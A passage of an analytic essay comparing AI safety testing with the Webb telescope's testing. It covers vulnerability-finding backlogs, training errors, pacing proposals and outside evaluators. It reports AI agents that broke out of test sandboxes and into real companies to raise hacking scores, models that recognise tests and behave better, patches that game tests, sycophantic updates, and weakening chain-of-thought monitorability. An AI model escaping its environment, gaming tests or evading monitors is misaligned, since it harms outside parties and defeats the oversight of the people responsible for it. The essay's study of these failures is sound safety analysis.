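| Stage | Findings |
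|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, so some of them may be false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the company's analysis of the dashboard's ledger, which lists each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

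Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two figures differ because they count different things. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The 217 include only flaws the ledger labels "fixed". By the broader count, maintainers have patched about 12%.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also argues that repairs have almost stopped. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the ledger showed only 15 more fixes. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by the same analyst, Patrick Garrity, had quoted 421 patched flaws from the dashboard in September. By that measure, maintainers patched 208 more in the same two months. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may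 partly explain its harsh tone.

Maintainers are still patching flaws, but they are falling behind. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to dashboard totals quoted in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported but unpatched flaws had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

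The bottleneck is human review. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A reviewer has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. Maintainers then have to agree that it needs fixing, and often they do not. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

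Findings also lose value as they wait. By September, maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

Mythos Preview greatly increased the number of faults found, but reviewers and maintainers could not keep up. Sending them more findings does little to make the software safer.

The evidence so far on whether AI can also speed up repairs is discouraging. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models to patch six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. Few patches met the standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Many closed only some of the routes, or satisfied the tests without removing the underlying cause. Some introduced new faults by subtly changing the program, which made them as unhelpful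 as the defective welds on Webb. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, so ordinary flaws may be easier to patch.

Large companies with paid security teams appear to have done better. In a progress report on Glasswing, Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The dashboard doesn't count flaws that partners fix in their own products, so the restricted release did more good than the dashboard's totals indicate, though outsiders can't measure how much more.

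Fable 5 became public only 18 days after the dashboard showed 97 patches. Maintainers had almost certainly not fixed most of the reported open-source flaws by then, so for that software Anthropic was relying mainly on its classifiers to prevent misuse. The nine weeks were useful for verification, but many findings waited in a queue throughout. Work on Webb was also deferred, but here the cause was a shortage of people to do the reviews and repairs.

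### Errors the developers made themselves

Some faults in AI models come from mistakes in carrying out the training plan. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes one. Early versions were too willing to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions an application's operator gives a model) and would help plan terrorist attacks. After tests exposed the behaviour, Anthropic realised that staff had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent it. Further training largely corrected the problem before release.

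This was rework, like the repair of Webb's thruster valves, because it restored what the plan already called for. Anthropic did not say whether it had to delay the release.

OpenAI caught a different mistake only after release. An update to ChatGPT in late April 2025 made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. According to OpenAI's postmortem, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. After users complained, it began withdrawing the update on 28 April, days after its release.

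Running the same tests on OpenAI's update for a few more weeks would probably have produced the same good results. The testers' doubts were a better warning, much like the readings from two instruments that correctly showed a flaw in Hubble's mirror but that Perkin-Elmer distrusted. OpenAI withdrew and corrected the update, so the rework came after release instead of before it. The company later said it would treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

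The error in Mythos Preview's training is harder to repair. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reward function also grades this reasoning, training may teach the model to write whatever scores well, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of the model's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time.

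A separate error of this kind had also affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had noticed it, but its checks still did not prevent the larger error from reaching Mythos Preview.

Redwood suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward function received. If 8% of the examples are affected, the chance that all 100 look normal is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The same check would miss the smaller error at least 99% of the time, so Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

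Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in the earlier models should have taken one person a few hours, and building a fairly reliable process to catch such errors a couple of weeks. It admits it is speculating about how Anthropic works. Even if the effort required were several times greater, it would be small compared with the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

Anthropic disclosed the error and gave Mythos Preview to its partners anyway, apparently without retraining it. It accepted the flaw and so spent no time on rework. Redwood points out that Anthropic's risk assessment did not depend much on the written reasoning, which made the decision easier to defend. Redwood also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. But it warns that later models could partly inherit the fault if developers start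 their training with the affected models' reasoning.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had found oversights late in its evaluation and was not confident it had found them all. Some mistakes concern the tests themselves. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card had described a change in how one test was graded, but the published scores did not yet include that change.

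### When testing time shrinks

Competition can also shorten testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

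Both reports relied on people who took part in the testing, several of them anonymous, and no public evidence links the shorter tests to a particular failure. It is also unclear how much testing OpenAI gave up. When JPL cut tests of Webb's cooler, GAO could compare the work with the plan. AI developers seldom publish a test plan in advance, so outsiders can see that testing time has shrunk but not which tests are missing.

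OpenAI's answer is plausible for tests that people already know how to write. A computer can run thousands of these overnight, so waiting another month would add little. Automation helps less with faults that nobody has thought to look for, or that appear only in long, realistic use. Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos Preview ran throughout its training, but it took weeks of work by the company's staff to bring out the most serious incidents.

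## Whether a planned delay in an AI project would improve safety assurance

In July 2026, people working at the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to an extract posted by Reece (2026), they wanted the option to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight".

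A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment. They broke into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Altman later said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new abilities.

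In September, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), cited two reasons for slowing down. These were OpenAI's incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but outlines a law for the most advanced developers.

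*AI*, a newsletter post about the second essay (Parekh, 2026), lists the essay's five principles. Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, not just before release. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

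Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers against misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

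### How much delay a wait causes

A 90-day wait would delay AI progress by much less than 90 days. Safety and security staff could use the new model from the first day, while other researchers continued to improve future models with the old one. The company would lose only the extra speed the new model would have given those researchers.

Suppose research goes 20% faster with the new model. During a 90-day wait, the researchers miss 18 days' worth of work at the old speed, which takes 15 days to make up at the new speed. If the new model doubled their speed, the same wait would set them back 45 days. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest. The testers get the full 90 days in both cases, so the rule gives them more time than it takes from research.

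By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the company by only a little over two days at a 20% speedup. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the pledge to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. Six of the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months, but the actual delay would again be much shorter.

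Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The waits alone would probably not add that much time. The limits on models' abilities might, but they work only if someone can tell whether safety has kept up.

### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that worry people now. They could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Today's models can, so researchers are now able to study those faults.

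The best reason to want more time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. If this is right, each more capable model weakens the main reason for confidence. Slowing the growth of abilities would keep that reason valid for longer while researchers looked for better ones.

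Monitoring is in a similar position. Developers often use one AI model to watch another, checking its actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. For the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and found that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), monitoring still helps, but the institute sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

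This decline comes with greater ability, not with the passing of time. Webb's detectors decayed while awaiting launch, but a stored model doesn't change, so the methods that work on it today will work on it next year. Researchers would also have plenty to do during a delay. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Why the time might buy little

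Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose considers alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, almost inseparable from research that makes them more capable. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on, and Belrose thinks the theory they produced had little value. A pause might bring back those conditions.

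Some of Belrose's readers disputed that alignment research needs ever larger models. The 2026 proposals also avoid much of the problem, because developers would train the new model first and then give safety researchers time with it. The objection still has some force because the next model may have faults that this one lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In that case, researchers would learn little about the next model from 90 days of work on this one, and they would have to start testing again each time.

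Rivals are a harder problem. Belrose doubted that a pause would ever win enough international support, and expected either too small a coalition or no pause at all. According to Parekh, Amodei acknowledges that six weeks is a lot in this race, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and their lead over China seldom exceeds a year. A careful developer that delays may simply lose its lead to a less careful one. The usual reply is that governments should prepare ways to slow everyone down before they need them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that without this preparation, coordination will come too late or by much worse means.

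Other critics accept the danger but doubt that a short delay is nearly enough. *We're not ready*, an older essay on pausing, argues that adequate protection would require progress in so many areas that even decades might not be enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to what it calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the belief that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

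Webb's history helps separate two parts of this disagreement. Good management would have prevented the solvent and wiring errors. A few months of careful work can also remove many such faults from an AI company, and the 18,000 security fixes may be an example. The unfolding sunshield was new, but its engineers could say precisely what it had to do. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to give a highly capable AI reliably good aims, so no one can estimate how many months that would take.

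*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that if, in some realistic scenarios, alignment research will not finish in time without restraint and the result would be disaster, then objections to restraint have to address those scenarios. That is fair, but it justifies looking for a delay that works rather than accepting just any delay. Delay also postpones benefits such as medical cures. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later.

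### Something to test against

Webb's engineers knew from their written requirements what they had to show. For example, the main mirror had to be at 55 kelvin or colder, so everyone would know if a cold test failed.

Anthropic's risk report also has a formal structure, with eight main claims supporting its assessment of misalignment. But one of them is that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and two careful people can read the same evidence and disagree about whether it supports those words. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could check. Cotra worries that people are planning audits before there is anything definite to audit.

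Even a written threshold may not settle the matter. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI begins to automate AI research, and changed it in its August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Part of the difficulty, according to the post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, is that the company's best tests of this kind have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Repeating those tests for 90 days would not help, so someone would have to spend the time writing harder ones.

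A delay with no requirement attached ends on a scheduled date. AISI instead set conditions for ending its own delay. In August, it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people. The institute stopped its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made all three by 1 October and could resume most of its work. The length of the pause depended on how long the changes took, but the conditions concerned what the institute had put in place, and the institute itself decided that it had met them.

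### One telescope, many copies

There was only one Webb, and its sunshield wore each time it was unfolded. By the end of testing, another full test would probably have done more harm than good. By contrast, a developer can save an AI model, make thousands of exact copies and test each one as hard as it likes without damaging the original. Extra testing time should therefore stay useful for longer in an AI project than it did on Webb.

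The advantage disappears if the developer keeps changing the model after the tests. It can also disappear if the model stays the same but the system around it differs from the one tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months from May 2025, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. The filters could have passed every test during that time, because the fault was in where they ran. Time alone did not expose this fault, just as it did not expose Webb's badly tightened lock nuts.

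Tests also have to resemble use. A language model, unlike Webb, may recognise a test and behave better than it would otherwise, and Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that this may happen more often than the company believes. More realistic tests could help, but they carry their own risks. In several of Anthropic's hacking tests, built by an outside partner, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, the model was on the open internet, and it broke into real companies' systems.

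### Inspectors who can stop the work

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the best evidence so far that outside inspection uncovers problems, though in this case it did so indirectly. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and reported three break-ins. In August, gathering material for a review by METR led Anthropic's staff to look again, and they found a set of records the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

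*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, workspace, and almost the same access to its systems as its risk assessment team. This is much more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had for their October review, when they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of that review, although it removed nothing.

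Giving evaluators more access has not yet given the public much more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw a great deal of private material and could freely publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Although that reason is plausible, readers must still trust METR's judgement, and safety assurance requires evidence that others can examine.

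In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies' staff, has too few people, and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The comparison with Webb supports the last two objections. In Webb's last years, NASA kept its own engineers at Northrop Grumman's plant and could hold up work until it signed off on an inspection. GAO's authority came from Congress, not NASA. Six evaluators who depend on an invitation are a start, but they resemble NASA's earlier, thinner supervision more than the system that replaced it. Amodei's proposed law would go further by letting testers block a release.

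### Who gains from being right

NASA's 2013 contract change left Northrop Grumman with less to gain from Webb's performance in orbit and more from finishing on time. AI companies have a similar incentive even without such a contract, because they earn money from models they release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself.

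Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. The October post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of the company's failings, which includes dropping an earlier commitment to slow down or stop by itself if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and points to costly decisions in the other direction, such as the delayed release of Mythos. Investors did not obviously punish the company for that delay, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

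Liability would tie a developer's income more closely to how its models behave. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. This resembles Young's suggestion that Northrop Grumman's fees should depend on the data Webb sent back. But a failed telescope costs its builder a known fee, while an AI disaster could cost far more than any company could pay. Mowshowitz also supports liability but thinks it is not enough on its own.

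The value of waiting also depends on how much people can undo afterwards. A long delay before releasing a chatbot that flatters its users may be worth little, because the developer can withdraw it, but a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. Using a model in research falls somewhere between the two, because a faulty model could pass its faults on to the systems it helps to build, and engineers might then have trouble tracing them. It would therefore be sensible to require a wait before such use begins.

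### Ninety days spent in two ways

How a company uses a delay matters more than how long the delay lasts, as an example with invented numbers can show. A company has trained a new model with a long list of known problems. There is also a 20% chance that the model has one serious fault nobody has found, such as a tendency to switch off monitoring during long tasks.

If the staff spend all 90 days on repairs and clear the entire list, the model will be safer. But unless one of the repairs happens to remove the hidden fault, there will still be a 20% chance that it is there, and the company will have no more reason for confidence about it than on the first day.

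Now suppose they spend the time on a test that catches the fault in 60% of models that have it and raises a false alarm in 5% of models that don't. If the model fails, the company may not release it. The chance of failure is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. If the model passes, the chance that it has the fault falls from 20% to 0.08 ÷ 0.84, or about 10%.

| Use of the 90 days | Chance of release on day 90 | Chance that a released model has the fault |
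|---|---|---|
| Repairs alone | 100% | 20% |
| A test that can stop the release | 84% | 10% |
| The same test, but the company releases the model whatever the result | 100% | 20% |
| A test the model usually recognises, so that it catches the fault only 10% of the time | 94% | 19% |
| Two tests that can each stop the release and have unrelated weaknesses | 75% | 4% |

A test that cannot stop a release protects the public no better than having no test, although the company learns more. If the model recognises that it is being tested, the test is almost as useless, and it may be worse in practice because the result will reassure people.

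When the model fails the main test, there is a 75% chance the fault is real. The staff then have to find it, but the easiest response is to train the model until it passes. That may remove the fault or only teach the model to do well on this test. Cotra has the same concern about the alignment scores that companies publish. To tell which happened, the company would need another test that it had kept out of training.

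A longer delay helps because people have to test, diagnose, retrain and test again in that order, even though computers can run many tests at once. If one round takes three weeks, a 90-day delay allows four rounds, while a 14-day delay is too short for even one. Testing should also come before most of the repairs, so that there is time to fix any serious fault it finds. Casani's team gave the same reason in 2010 for reordering Webb's cold tests.

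### A joint international project

Several countries could also build the most advanced AI in a joint project instead of racing. If all the leading developers took part, nobody would have to release a model early to stay ahead, which would make long delays feasible.

It is unclear whether a joint AI project would use a planned delay well. Webb had no competitor, yet its managers cut tests and rewarded early deliveries because money was short and Congress had nearly cancelled the telescope. Governments paying for the AI project would have their own budgets, elections and promises to consider, which could put similar pressure on its managers.

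Webb was also an international project, which made one kind of inspection harder because NASA said its launch experts could not be accountable for a rocket that the European Space Agency was providing. The two agencies were friendly and the rocket was well known. Partners who distrust each other would find it much harder to let foreign inspectors examine their most valuable software. Amodei treats the difficulty of verifying compliance as a central problem in any agreement with authoritarian governments. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them respond to failures but would not let either inspect the other's work.

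A joint project would also need outside inspectors. If every major government were a partner, most people able to judge the work would have an interest in its success. NASA was judging its own work in 2019, when it declared all of the review board's recommendations closed after the board had finished its work. The founding agreement could create a separate inspectorate, set the requirements a model must meet before anyone uses it, and specify who can order a stop. It would also have to prevent any partner from copying the model, since a country that disagreed with an order to stop could otherwise leave and continue alone.
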